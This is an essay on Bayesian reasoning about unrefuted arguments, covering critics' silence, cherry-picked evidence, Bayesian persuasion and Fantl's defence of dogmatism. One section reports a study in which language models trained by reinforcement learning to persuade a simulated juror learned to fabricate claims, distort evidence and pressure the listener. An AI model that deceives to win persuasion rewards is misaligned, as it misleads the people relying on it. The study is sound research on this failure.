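Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, describe a trade-off in any such test between the hit rate (here r) and the false-positive rate (here a). Both depend on how much evidence the tester demands before reporting a positive result. If the reader above resolved to object whenever he felt uneasy, he might catch 14 of the 20 flaws but also fault 9 of the 20 good arguments. Finding no flaw would then give a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 1.5, and thinking he had found one would give 0.88 instead of 0.73. A stricter reader learns more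 from the arguments he passes and less from those he rejects. The reader should therefore read the test arguments as he normally reads, and the friend should not tell him how many are flawed.

A reader should repeat the test for each subject he wants to judge, because skill at finding errors in statistics need not carry over to ancient inscriptions. He should also vary the time he spends. Suppose he finds 15% of flaws in ten minutes and 50% in three hours, and wrongly objects to 10% of sound arguments in both cases. After ten minutes, he is about 1.06 times as likely to find nothing in a sound argument as in a flawed one. After three hours, he is 1.8 times as likely. A longer search can also produce more false objections, since a determined reader may talk himself into one.

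Confirmation bias gives a reader reason to score himself separately on arguments for welcome and unwelcome conclusions. Fantl warns that the bias makes apparent flaws weak evidence, and this can happen even to a skilled reader. Suppose someone catches 90% of real flaws but also faults 60% of good arguments against his own politics. If he finds an apparent flaw in such an argument, the ratio is 0.9, and he should lower a 10% probability for its conclusion only to about 9%. He may still find the objection as decisive as one he would make about geometry.

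Planted flaws are probably easier to find than those in published books, whose authors had years to remove the obvious ones, so scores from the test are likely to overstate r. A reader can improve his r by studying the usual objections before he judges an argument, and Fantl thinks this is one reason for authors to present the other side's case thoroughly. A reader who has seen the best objections and the replies to them is more likely to notice a mistake, and so has more reason to be persuaded if he finds none. Fantl mentions a paper by William Lycan, a materialist about the mind for forty years, that only defends dualism, the view he rejects.

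### When critics say nothing

Readers often support their own judgement of an argument by pointing out that nobody has refuted it. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and usually class it as a fallacy. Hahn and colleagues compare believing in ghosts because nobody has proved that they don't exist with calling a drug safe because nobody has found side effects, which can be a reasonable inference. In Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 Bayesian account, the strength of such an inference depends on the conclusion's prior probability and on how likely the missing evidence would have been to appear. Proper tests would probably have revealed that a drug was harmful, but if nobody has tested it, the absence of reported side effects is very weak evidence that it is safe.

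The account describes a test by its sensitivity, the chance of a positive result when there is something to find, and its selectivity, the chance of a negative result when there is nothing. Suppose a critic would find and publicise a real flaw 30% of the time (a sensitivity of 0.3) and would publicly object to a good argument 5% of the time (a selectivity of 0.95). If the argument is equally likely to be good or flawed, a published objection raises the chance that it is flawed from 50% to 86%, while silence raises the chance that it is good only from 50% to 58%. At even odds, a positive result is the stronger evidence whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn think many clinical and psychological tests are like this.

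People seem to reason roughly in line with the account. Hahn and colleagues asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a dialogue should be by an argument. Ratings averaged 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones.

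They also explain when silence can support a positive conclusion, as the believer in ghosts wants it to. Suppose an organiser says that Smith hasn't said he is not coming to the staff picnic. The listener learns nothing about Smith if nobody has replied yet, but can conclude that he is coming if everybody has. The inference gets stronger as more replies arrive. Hahn and colleagues call the completeness of such a record its epistemic closure. They tested the idea on 72 students, using a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper archives. The students gave this kind of inference some weight, rating it 3.36 out of 10 on average and 6.16 for the library catalogue.

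The lack of a rebuttal matters only if critics have read the argument. Suppose that, besides the earlier reader with r = a = 0.1, whose own check adds nothing, five critics have read it, and each has a 30% chance of finding a flaw and making it known. Assume for now that they work independently and never attack a good argument. The chance that none of them reports a flaw in a flawed argument is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The reader misses the flaw 90% of the time, so a flawed argument survives all six people about 15% of the time. Replacing (1 − r) with 0.15 in the formula for deductive arguments gives a ratio of about 4.9, which should raise the reader's confidence in the conclusion from 10% to 35%.

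If the five critics all miss the same flaws, they count as a single critic, and the ratio is about 1.5 and the probability 14%. This could happen if all five trained under the same professor or relied on the same mistranslated king list.

Critics can also fail together without any shared training, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are beyond all five critics, and each critic independently catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% of flaws overall, but the ratio is only 1.9. Adding a thousand similar critics would barely raise it, because they would miss the same half. False objections reduce the ratio too. If each of the original five independent critics would publicly fault 5% of good arguments, they would also be less likely to all stay silent about a good argument, and the ratio would fall from 4.9 to about 3.9.

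The 30% figure has to account for everything that could prevent an objection from reaching the reader. A critic might find the flaw 75% of the time after reading the book, but read it only half the time, and publish the objection where the reader would see it 80% of the time. Multiplying these gives 30%. If the critic had only a 10% chance of reading the book, the result would be 6%, and the silence of five independent critics would give a ratio of only 1.4.

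There are many innocent reasons for silence:

- The critics have never heard of the argument, or the book is out of print or behind a paywall.
- They think it is too silly or too minor to answer, or expect no professional credit for answering it.
- They would need weeks to check it and have other work.
- They lack access to the data, the code or the original inscriptions.
- They don't want to give the author publicity or start a quarrel.
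- They have answered it, but in a language or journal that the reader did not search.

These reasons apply especially often to the kind of book that impressed Alexander. He observed that historians rarely rebut pseudohistory point by point, unlike biologists, who have done so with creationism. A lack of detailed replies to a new chronology is therefore weak evidence for it. The absence of replies is stronger evidence when critics have a strong motive to look for flaws, but even then a flaw can last for years, as the gap in the collider's safety case did.

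The reader can often get better evidence than silence by asking a specialist to read the argument and report back, and he then doesn't have to guess whether anyone has checked it. Suppose the specialist catches 90% of flaws and wrongly faults 10% of good arguments. If she finds nothing wrong, the ratio is 7.15, compared with 4.9 for the silence of the five independent critics, and the reader should raise his confidence in the conclusion from 10% to 44%.

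## Adjusting for the arguer's motives and choice of argument

An author has usually chosen an argument over others before any critic sees it. Someone who writes twenty versions of a case and publishes the one that convinced the most friends is more likely to have an argument that looks compelling, whether or not the conclusion is true. In the model, this raises c for authors who have no good argument. It also matters whether the author would have argued for the conclusion if it were false.

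### Writing the conclusion first

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes that contain diamonds. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of B pays more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A.

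Yudkowsky argues that nothing the arguer adds above the bottom line can change how often such bottom lines are true. The line shows which owner bid more. It could be slight evidence for B if owners with promising boxes bid higher, or against B if owners with poor boxes do. A curious inquirer would instead list the signs on both boxes and only then write down a probability for B, such as 85%. Different signs would have led to a different number, so the number is evidence about the diamond.

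If money alone decided which side the arguer took, the fact that he argues for box B has a likelihood ratio of 1, as Yudkowsky says. dkl9 replies that convincing cases for false claims are often hard to make, but this mostly concerns whether the arguer convinces the reader, not which side he takes. His success in convincing the reader has a likelihood ratio above 1 if convincing cases are harder to make for empty boxes. dkl9 is therefore right about a reader who depends on the arguer for the facts, provided that the arguer cannot invent signs and does not have an endless supply of real ones. But a reader who has already examined both boxes learns nothing from the speech, however good it is.

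The facts in a selected argument still count, but their weight depends on how the speaker selected them. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that tosses 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, and a few cases show why:

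- If the speaker chose those three tosses before seeing any results, each head has a ratio of 2. Together they have a ratio of 8, and the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker always names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three, the listener has learned only that there were at least three. The probability is 59%.
- If the speaker names every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the probability is 6%.

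The listener should therefore update on the fact that a speaker who chooses what to report in a certain way said these words, not as if he had seen the three tosses himself.

Both essays warn against using this adjustment as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Yudkowsky calls such an excuse a "Fully General Counterargument" because it works equally well against any opponent. He also notes that people annoyed by an argument usually know the subject already, including the best points on their own side. They have no reason to think the speaker is hiding something they haven't heard, so a new fact should change their beliefs as much as it normally would. The speaker's choice of arguments matters most to someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

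### The best of many drafts

The effect of selection on c is easy to calculate. Suppose each flawed draft has a chance q of looking compelling, the drafts succeed or fail independently, and the arguer shows the best of n. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

c = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of q = 0.1, s = 0.6, a = 0.1 and r = 0.3, so this reader catches 30% of flaws and wrongly faults 10% of good arguments.

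| Drafts (n) | c | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H, starting from 10% | Ratio if the arguer can also test drafts against this reader's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8.1 | 47% | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 12% | 0.95 |

A reader with this modest skill learns a lot from finding an author's only draft compelling, because a single flawed draft rarely looks compelling. He learns almost nothing from the same essay if the author chose it as the best of fifty drafts. The text doesn't show how many drafts there were, so he has to estimate that number, n, from what he knows about the author.

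The ratio in the third column never falls below about 1.17, however many drafts the arguer writes. Even when every false claim has a compelling argument, this reader catches 30% of the flawed arguments and rejects only 10% of the good ones. He loses that protection if the arguer knows which flaws he will notice, perhaps from trying the drafts on people like him. A flawed draft then succeeds if it looks compelling and contains a flaw he would miss, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. The chance that at least one of fifty drafts succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or 97%. Good arguments survive his inspection only 90% of the time, so finding no flaw slightly lowers the probability of H.

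The ratio is below one only if authors with good arguments do not test them in the same way. If they also removed everything this reader would wrongly object to, a would be zero and the ratio would be 1.02.

If fifty amateur historians each write one book saying what they believe, and a reader hears only about the most convincing, the selection is much the same as if one author had written fifty drafts and published the most convincing. But one author's drafts may repeat the same mistake, so fifty of them may be worth only a few independent attempts.

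The difficulty of making a flawed argument look compelling matters as much as the number of attempts. If only one flawed draft in a thousand looks compelling, an arguer who writes fifty has about a 5% chance of producing one that does, and the ratio is still 16. dkl9's objection is strongest for claims like this. A dishonest author could write fifty false proofs in school geometry without fooling a competent teacher, but might need only a few attempts to write a plausible story about why a Bronze Age city fell.

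### Inferring what the arguer left out

Economists have studied how a listener should respond to someone who can hide facts but cannot fake them. Suppose an author has radiocarbon dates from ten samples and wants readers to believe that a city burned late. He publishes four late dates. A reader who knows there were ten samples can infer that the other six dates are probably early, because the author would have published any late ones. An author who expects this inference gains nothing by hiding a late date and little by hiding an early one. The reader can therefore work out roughly what all ten samples show, even though the author tried to mislead him.

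Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether a decision-maker relying on an interested party also needs a competing advocate to bring out the facts. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the interested party wants. It is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can still help if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to serve the advocates' own welfare.

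Someone reading an outsider's book on the pharaohs seldom meets the conditions for relying on a single advocate. He doesn't know how many inscriptions exist, so he can't tell what is missing. He also can't safely assume the worst about every omission, because the author may never have heard of the missing inscription. He would do better to read an opponent too. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but that this works less well for questions with many sides. For example, two authors who defend rival late dates for the burning of a city both have reason to omit evidence that it burned early.

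An arguer can gain even if the listener knows exactly how he gathered his evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses whom to question and what forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

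A perfectly accurate investigation would get the prosecutor a conviction in 30% of cases. He does better with one that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge then assigns each of these 60 people a probability of guilt of exactly 50%, so she convicts them all, knowing that half are innocent.

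The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or about 2.3, which is the upper bound for a false-success rate of 3/7. The judge's probabilities still average 30% over the 100 cases, as Bayes' rule requires. The prosecutor cannot change that average, but he can bring as many cases as possible just over the judge's threshold. A reader who starts at 10% and accepts anything that reaches 50% is open to the same tactic. If an arguer persuaded this reader of every true claim and a ninth of the false ones, the reader would accept 20 claims in every 100, of which 10 would be false.

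The result depends on the judge seeing which investigation the prosecutor chose, and on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort its findings. Readers of a book usually don't know how the author searched or what he discarded. If the prosecutor could secretly run ten investigations and report only the best, the judge would be more like someone reading the best of ten drafts.

Even complete and accurate statistics can support a false explanation. In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), a sender chooses which variables to show a listener and proposes a causal story that connects them. The listener sees correct statistics for every variable shown. A naive listener accepts any story that fits the statistics, so if two variables are correlated, the sender can persuade him that one causes the other without showing anything else. A sophisticated listener accepts a story only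 if the statistics rule out every rival story about the variables he knows of.

Burkovskaya and Starkov show how a business school could mislead a sophisticated listener about the value of an MBA. In their example, ability and social skills make people more likely to take the degree and also raise their pay, but the degree itself has no effect on pay. An employee suspects that MBAs are correlated with high pay because high earners go to business school. The school points out that people with more job experience earn more but are no more likely to have an MBA. If high pay led people to take the degree, experienced people would be more likely to have one. The employee therefore rules out his explanation and, since he knows of no common cause, concludes that the degree raises pay.

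His employer will find it hard to correct him. If she tells him about ability, he can see that ability affects both the degree and pay, but the two remain correlated among people of equal ability. To remove the apparent effect, she has to name every common cause, and there could be many, whereas the school needed only one extra variable. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that one or two well-chosen variables are often enough to establish a causal link, while disproving one can take an impractical number. However, no selection of variables can persuade a sophisticated listener that causation runs in the opposite direction to the truth.

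The model assumes that the listener sees the exact relationships between variables, with no sampling error, and it does not allow for causes he hasn't heard of. A real employee could suspect a hidden common cause without being able to name it, which should make him less confident than the model's sophisticated listener. But he still couldn't point to a specific flaw in the school's argument.

### Weak arguments that count against their conclusions

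A listener who expects to hear the speaker's best evidence should sometimes become less confident in the speaker's conclusion after hearing evidence for it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. The judge knows that one contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

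The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how the contestant chooses the stick. If every length is equally likely, a 6-inch stick picked at random raises the chance that the average is above 5 inches from 50% to 58%. But if the "longer" contestant has shown the longest of the five, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches, and the chance falls to 4%. The longest stick favours "longer" only if it is more than about 7.7 inches.

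Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. The participants first saw a set of sticks 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches long and said which one each contestant would show. Then, as the judge, they saw one stick and used a slider to show which verdict they thought was right. Some saw only weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer".

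After seeing weak evidence, the 485 participants (67%) who expected contestants to show their strongest stick moved away from the contestant's side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 stayed at an average of 50.1. The first group moved in the right direction, but far less than someone certain that the contestant would show the longest stick should have.

Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so some other difference between the groups, such as attentiveness, could explain part of the result. They checked for this with attention tests and written explanations. Of the mathematical models they fitted to the judgements, the best treated the two groups as different kinds of listener, but its advantage over simpler models was small compared with the margin of error. The game is also simpler than most arguments, because everyone knows how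 strong a stick could be, while few readers know what the best possible argument for a new chronology would look like.

*Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes on Gwern.net, calculates how much the weight of a speaker's arguments depends on how many he had to choose from. Each argument's quality is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and an average of 1.05 if the claim is true or 0.95 if it is false. A speaker presents his four best arguments, with qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above both averages, and a listener who took them at face value would get a combined likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favor of the claim.

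But every argument the speaker left out must be no better than 1.07, and an argument that weak is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so each omitted argument multiplies the ratio by 0.74. If the speaker had six arguments and left out two, the ratio is 1.29, and the four he gave still support the claim. If he had ten and left out six, the ratio is 0.40, and a listener who initially gave the claim a 10% chance should lower that to about 4%.

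The notes offer this kind of reasoning as a possible explanation of the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens people's belief in the original error. They also report that Haglin (2017) failed to reproduce the effect in a study about flu vaccines, and that several other studies did not find it. A weak argument can rationally backfire, but this does not show that people usually react to corrections this way.

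Backfiring also requires a speaker who would have known about any stronger evidence. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 undergraduates in Cardiff a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at university. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, before and after reading a reference. Ratings fell when the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his A-level course wrote only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. They did not change reliably when the same reference came from a tutor who met him once a term. The same sentence from the teacher raised ratings when it followed strong praise of his mathematics.

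Harris and colleagues attribute the fall to what the teacher failed to mention. Silence about James's ability counts against him if it is more likely when he is bad at mathematics than when he is good. To use invented numbers, a teacher might praise the mathematics of 80% of talented pupils and 5% of untalented ones. The teacher would then be silent about 20% of the talented pupils and 95% of the untalented ones, a ratio of 0.21. A tutor who would praise only 10% and 2% would be silent about 90% and 98%, a ratio of 0.92, so the tutor's silence is much weaker evidence. Participants' own estimates fitted this account. Among those who read only the weak reference, four gave probabilities under which silence should not count against James, and none of them lowered their rating.

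The economist Bryan Caplan applies the same reasoning to arguments between friends in *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma*. If someone sends you an article in favour of X, he says, you should ask whether it is stronger or weaker than you expected from that person. A mediocre argument from a brilliant friend should move you away from X, because if he couldn't find a better one, it probably doesn't exist. A poor argument from someone who barely knows the subject should move you much less.

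If the brilliant friend stops sending articles, he may have given up on the reader, but he may also have run out of arguments, so his silence is some evidence against his view. Caplan concludes that both sides have a reason to keep arguing forever, because each wants to avoid looking as if it has run out of arguments and to draw attention to the other's silence. His solution is to build a reputation for speaking only when one has something new to say, so that listeners take silence to mean that the case has already been made.

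Yudkowsky describes the same pattern within a single speech, in a comment below *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*. The listener's confidence that box B holds the diamond should rise with each point the arguer makes and drop when he says "Therefore", because that shows he has no more points. In an example that ignores how strong the points are, the arguer has another point to make at each step, including the first, 80% of the time if B holds the diamond and 60% of the time if it does not. A listener who starts at 50% should be at 70% after three points and fall to 54% if the arguer stops there. If he stops after two, the listener should end at 47%.

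The drop depends on why the arguer stopped. Another commenter imagined lightning killing the arguer in mid-speech, which would be no evidence of how many points he had left. An editor's word limit can also cut an arguer off, so a short magazine article should not count against its author as a short book might.

### Training a model to persuade

Software can now automate this selection. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many responses, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. If the model is rewarded for changing the listener's mind, training works like testing a very large number of drafts on the listener and choosing among them.

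Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to persuade a simulated juror. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, keeping 100 for testing. The model being trained acted as the prosecutor. It had to use a fixed list of evidence and was not instructed to lie. A larger model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The reward depended almost entirely on how far that probability rose, with a small bonus for using the correct format.

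With a juror that began at 10%, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised the juror's probability by 49 percentage points on average, and after 100 training steps it achieved a rise of 86 points. Over the same steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its mind. Fabrications also increased when the model tried to persuade a buyer to view a house and a patient to eat better, two tasks that Wei and colleagues had not used in training.

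An 86-point increase takes the juror's probability of guilt from 10% to an average of 96%. If 10% had been an accurate estimate of how often defendants were guilty, a Bayesian juror's probabilities would still have averaged 10%, as in the prosecutor example. Wei and colleagues chose the 10% to make the juror stubborn, so part of the rise may have been a fair response to the evidence. But a juror who ends up almost certain of guilt in nearly every case can learn little about whether a particular defendant is guilty from being convinced.

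Fabrication and appeals to logic were both associated with large changes of mind, and the reward did not distinguish between them. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty for misleading or coercive tactics, Qwen3-4B used 57% fewer of them, but its persuasiveness improved by only 27%. They got a better balance by first training the models on honest examples from a stronger model.

These results show that training for persuasion can raise c without anyone intending to deceive. But they came from small models persuading another model, which also counted the fabrications, and they don't show how often a human juror would have believed the false claims. A reader who could check the list of evidence would catch many of the fabrications, but someone reading about an unfamiliar subject usually has no such list.

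The trained models also became worse at recognising false claims. Wei and colleagues showed them fabricated statements from earlier trials and asked whether the evidence supported each one. Later versions accepted more of the same statements than earlier versions did. Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used misleading tactics about as often as before.

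### Money, reputation and sincere conviction

Barnett and colleagues begin their paper with a remark that Mandy Rice-Davies made in 1963 about a man's denial, "Well, he would [say that], wouldn't he?" If he would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true, his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader can likewise ask whether an author would have argued for H even if H were false, because the decision to argue for H has its own likelihood ratio. The reader can multiply that ratio by the one for failing to find a flaw, provided they estimate the second ratio given that the author chose to argue for H.

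Money often determines which side a person takes. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* asked whether there was any hope for lawyers, who are trained to start with the conclusion and then supply reasons. A lawyer's decision to argue for a client is almost no evidence that the client is right (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), but readers know this and can allow for it. Paying for researchers and test audiences may do more damage, because it lets the arguer try more drafts.

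The effects of reputation depend on the audience. A historian whose colleagues check footnotes has reason to abandon drafts with mistakes they would notice, so her flawed arguments are less likely to reach readers. An author whose reputation depends on entertaining a general audience has less reason to worry about footnotes. The historian may also have defended one theory for thirty years and would be humiliated to give it up. She would probably keep defending it even if new evidence went against it, so her latest defence is weaker evidence for the theory than her original decision to adopt it.

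Sincerity should reassure readers less than it often does, because an author who would not knowingly use a bad argument can still select among arguments in his own head. Yudkowsky's example is a driver who hears his brakes squeal and looks for reasons why they might not need repair. He may believe every reason he finds, but his real rule is never to repair anything expensive. Another commenter observed that someone who deliberates until the arguments favour the conclusion he wants will almost certainly reach it eventually. An author who has considered fifty lines of thought and kept the one that convinced him may have forgotten the other forty-nine, and so be unable to tell the reader about them.

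Most people fall somewhere between the clever arguer and the curious inquirer. Another commenter gave the example of an author who starts with a tentative answer of 65, examines evidence that supports 45, and settles on 55. The commenter recommended judging how much an author has bent the evidence by looking at his record of accuracy, checking whether he had an incentive to be biased, and spot-checking for missing evidence. A reader could pick a few findings at random from a standard reference work and see whether the author deals with them, since findings picked from the author's own book would not reveal what he had left out.

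Arguing against one's own interest can be strong evidence, because few people do it without good reason. For example, an archaeologist whose career rests on the standard chronology might publicly reject it 20% of the time if it were wrong and 1% of the time if it were right (all the rates here are invented). Her rejection would be 20 times as likely if the chronology were wrong as if it were right, so it should raise a reader's probability that the chronology is wrong from 10% to 69%. An outsider with a publishing contract might attack the chronology 90% of the time if it were wrong and 80% of the time if it were right, which makes the attack only 1.1 times as likely if the chronology is wrong.

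The reader needs to know what her interests are. Someone who leaves a profession and denounces it may lose a salary but gain a book contract, a new audience or revenge on a former employer. He also needs to know how he came to hear of her. If a hundred archaeologists are in her position and decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will reject the chronology even if it is right. If he would have heard about any such dissenter, and knows only that there is at least one, he should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which raises the probability that the chronology is wrong from 10% to 15%. If he also learns that the other ninety-nine still accept the chronology, the evidence supports it, because about twenty of them should have rejected it if it were wrong.

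## Combining the result with the prior and with other arguments

Once a reader has a likelihood ratio that allows for his own skill and the arguer's motives, he multiplies his prior odds by it. The table shows how different priors change when the ratio is 1.75, for a reader who catches half of all flaws, and when it is 7.15, for a reader who catches nine-tenths.

| Probability before | After a ratio of 1.75 | After a ratio of 7.15 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
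|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 1 |
| 10% | 16% | 44% | 9 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.7% | 999 |

Someone who raises their probability for a conclusion from 0.1% to 0.7% looks stubborn next to someone who goes from 10% to 44%, but both have multiplied their odds by 7.15. If two people agree about the strength of an argument and still disagree about its conclusion, they should discuss their priors.

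Uncertainty about the prior can matter more than uncertainty about the likelihood ratio. If a reader can't say whether his prior for a new chronology is 1% or 10%, a ratio of 7.15 means his posterior could be anywhere between 7% and 44%. He would learn more by finding out how often outsiders have overturned an established chronology than by rereading chapter three.

### Motion, and 1 = 0

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that nothing moves. To cross a room, a walker must first get halfway, then cover half of what remains, and so on without end. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks, so nobody can cross a room. The usual answer is that the distances add up to a finite length and the time needed for each shrinks too, but many people who have never studied infinite series can't give that answer.

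Fantl says that these people still know that things move. He finds it plausible that first encountering Zeno's argument does not weaken their support for that belief at all. Bayes' rule gives nearly the same answer. If someone thinks there is one chance in a trillion that nothing moves, a ratio of 7.15 raises that chance to about seven in a trillion.

Trick proofs that 1 equals 0 are harder for Fantl to explain. He admits that his principle about amateurs doesn't cover them, because they use elementary algebra that most people can judge. The principle also doesn't explain why a great mathematician who can't find an error in a new proof that 1 equals 0 should stay confident that it is wrong.

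A very low prior explains both cases. Suppose the mathematician fails to find the error in only one in 10,000 bad proofs, so her likelihood ratio is at most 10,000. If her prior probability that 1 equals 0 was one in a trillion, it should now be at most one in a hundred million, and she should keep looking for the mistake. Hardly any opinion about history, diet or taxation deserves a prior that low, so these examples do not show that people may treat unanswered arguments on such subjects the same way.

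### Fantl's defence of dogmatism

Fantl thinks that knowledge of some controversial claims can survive too. He holds that people can sometimes still know something after dismissing a relevant counterargument that they can find no flaw in. A counterargument is "relevant" if it would convince many people even if they had all of the believer's evidence. Fantl calls his position forward-looking dogmatism, to distinguish it from James Pryor's dogmatism, which concerns whether a belief needs independent reasons in the first place.

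He begins with the Principle of Modesty, which says that for any controversial claim a layperson knows, there could easily be a relevant counterargument that this person cannot fault. Clever people want to defend the other side, and many of them use methods that laypeople cannot assess. His second premise is the lesson he drew from Galadriel's mirror, that finding what could easily have been there often changes little. He concludes that people who know a controversial claim can sometimes still know it after meeting a counterargument they cannot answer. Like Kelly, he compares two explanations for failing to answer an argument, and asks whether it would be a greater miracle for a well-supported belief to be wrong or for somebody clever to have produced a misleading argument.

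Bayes' rule limits how much an expected event can change a probability:

probability of H after E ≤ probability of H before E / probability of E beforehand

Failing to rebut an argument for H can raise a reader's probability for H from 10% to at most 11% if he thought it 90% likely that he would meet such an argument and fail to rebut it. But Fantl says that an argument "could easily" exist if there is a significant chance that it does, even when the person thinks it more likely that there is none. If that chance was only 30%, the probability of H could rise from 10% to as much as 33%. Fantl's second premise is therefore safest when the person's prior for H is very low or the argument was almost certain to turn up. He claims only that knowledge sometimes survives, and concedes that someone who only just knew something might lose that knowledge.

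His conclusion also requires that people know some controversial claims to begin with. He defends this in general terms rather than case by case, pointing out that even philosophers who think disagreement should often make us much less confident try to avoid suspending judgement on everything controversial. Adam Elga calls this danger "the problem of spinelessness". David Christensen considers two friends who calculate their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. He thinks one of them may sometimes stay confident, because she can rule out that she was joking or careless, but not that her friend was.

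Ballantyne is less optimistic. He imagines someone who studied the economics of government spending fifteen years ago and now finds hundreds of articles on it that she has not read. He thinks that in many such cases the old opinion is no longer rational. Fantl replies that they disagree mainly about how often this happens. He holds that people who have never read a work of Holocaust denial still know that the Holocaust happened.

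### Mill's demand

Mill writes in *On Liberty* that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He says people who cannot refute the other side should suspend judgement, even if nobody has refuted their own reasons. Someone who believes anyway, Mill says, is either following authority or choosing the side he likes.

Taken literally, this demand would require a person who cannot answer Zeno's arguments to suspend judgement about whether things move. Fantl denies that the demand always applies, but accepts that people may often need to have refuted some of the best opposing arguments.

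Elsewhere Mill demands less. He says we may presume an opinion true if people have had every opportunity to contest it and nobody has refuted it. A layperson's belief in evolution can meet this condition because biologists have answered the creationists in public, even if the layperson can't repeat the answers.

Some philosophers defend a requirement like Mill's by saying that a person must be able to show others the justification for a belief. Fantl cites Aikin and Wieland, as well as Markus Lammenranta, who holds that a justified believer must have reasons that would convince other people. But Fantl describes a murderer who finds somebody else's fingerprints on the weapon. The murderer can't explain them and could not convince a jury of his guilt, yet his memory of the crime still justifies his belief that he did it. A defender of the requirement could restrict it to beliefs that rest on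 evidence everyone can inspect.

Fairness is another reason to answer one's opponents. Fantl quotes the law professor Stephen Carter, who says that if I want a genuine chance to convert you, I owe you the same chance. Fantl admits that in practice he is much more comfortable with his own closed-mindedness than with other people's. Carter's point applies to estimating priors and ratios. A reader should judge an opponent's argument by the same standards as his own, though one argument may still be stronger by those standards.

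### The dogmatism paradox

If Fantl is right that people may dismiss arguments against what they know, they might seem entitled to ignore all contrary evidence. Saul Kripke presented a paradox about this in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version the following year. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

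The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates this with an example from Roy Sorensen. A driver knows that his car is in the parking lot. He infers that if his reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like it towed away, the report is misleading. Doug then makes that report, and the driver concludes it is misleading. By the same reasoning, he could dismiss a phone call from the towing company and even his own failure to find the car.

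Harman answers that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. The driver knew where his car was, but after Doug's report he may no longer know, so he can't use that knowledge to dismiss the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver initially gives a 1% chance that his car has been towed. Doug would report seeing such a car towed 50% of the time if the driver's car had been towed and 0.1% of the time if it had not. The chance that the car has been towed and Doug will say so is 0.5%, so the driver can be 99.5% sure that "if Doug reports this, he is wrong". After the report, however, the chance that the car has been towed is 83%. The driver was nearly certain of the conditional mainly because he did not expect Doug to report anything.

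Fantl accepts Harman's answer for unexpected evidence like Doug's report, but thinks it seldom applies to the persuasive arguments people should expect against controversial opinions. If Doug were a practical joker who claimed every day to have seen the car towed, his report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the driver could keep believing his car was in the lot.

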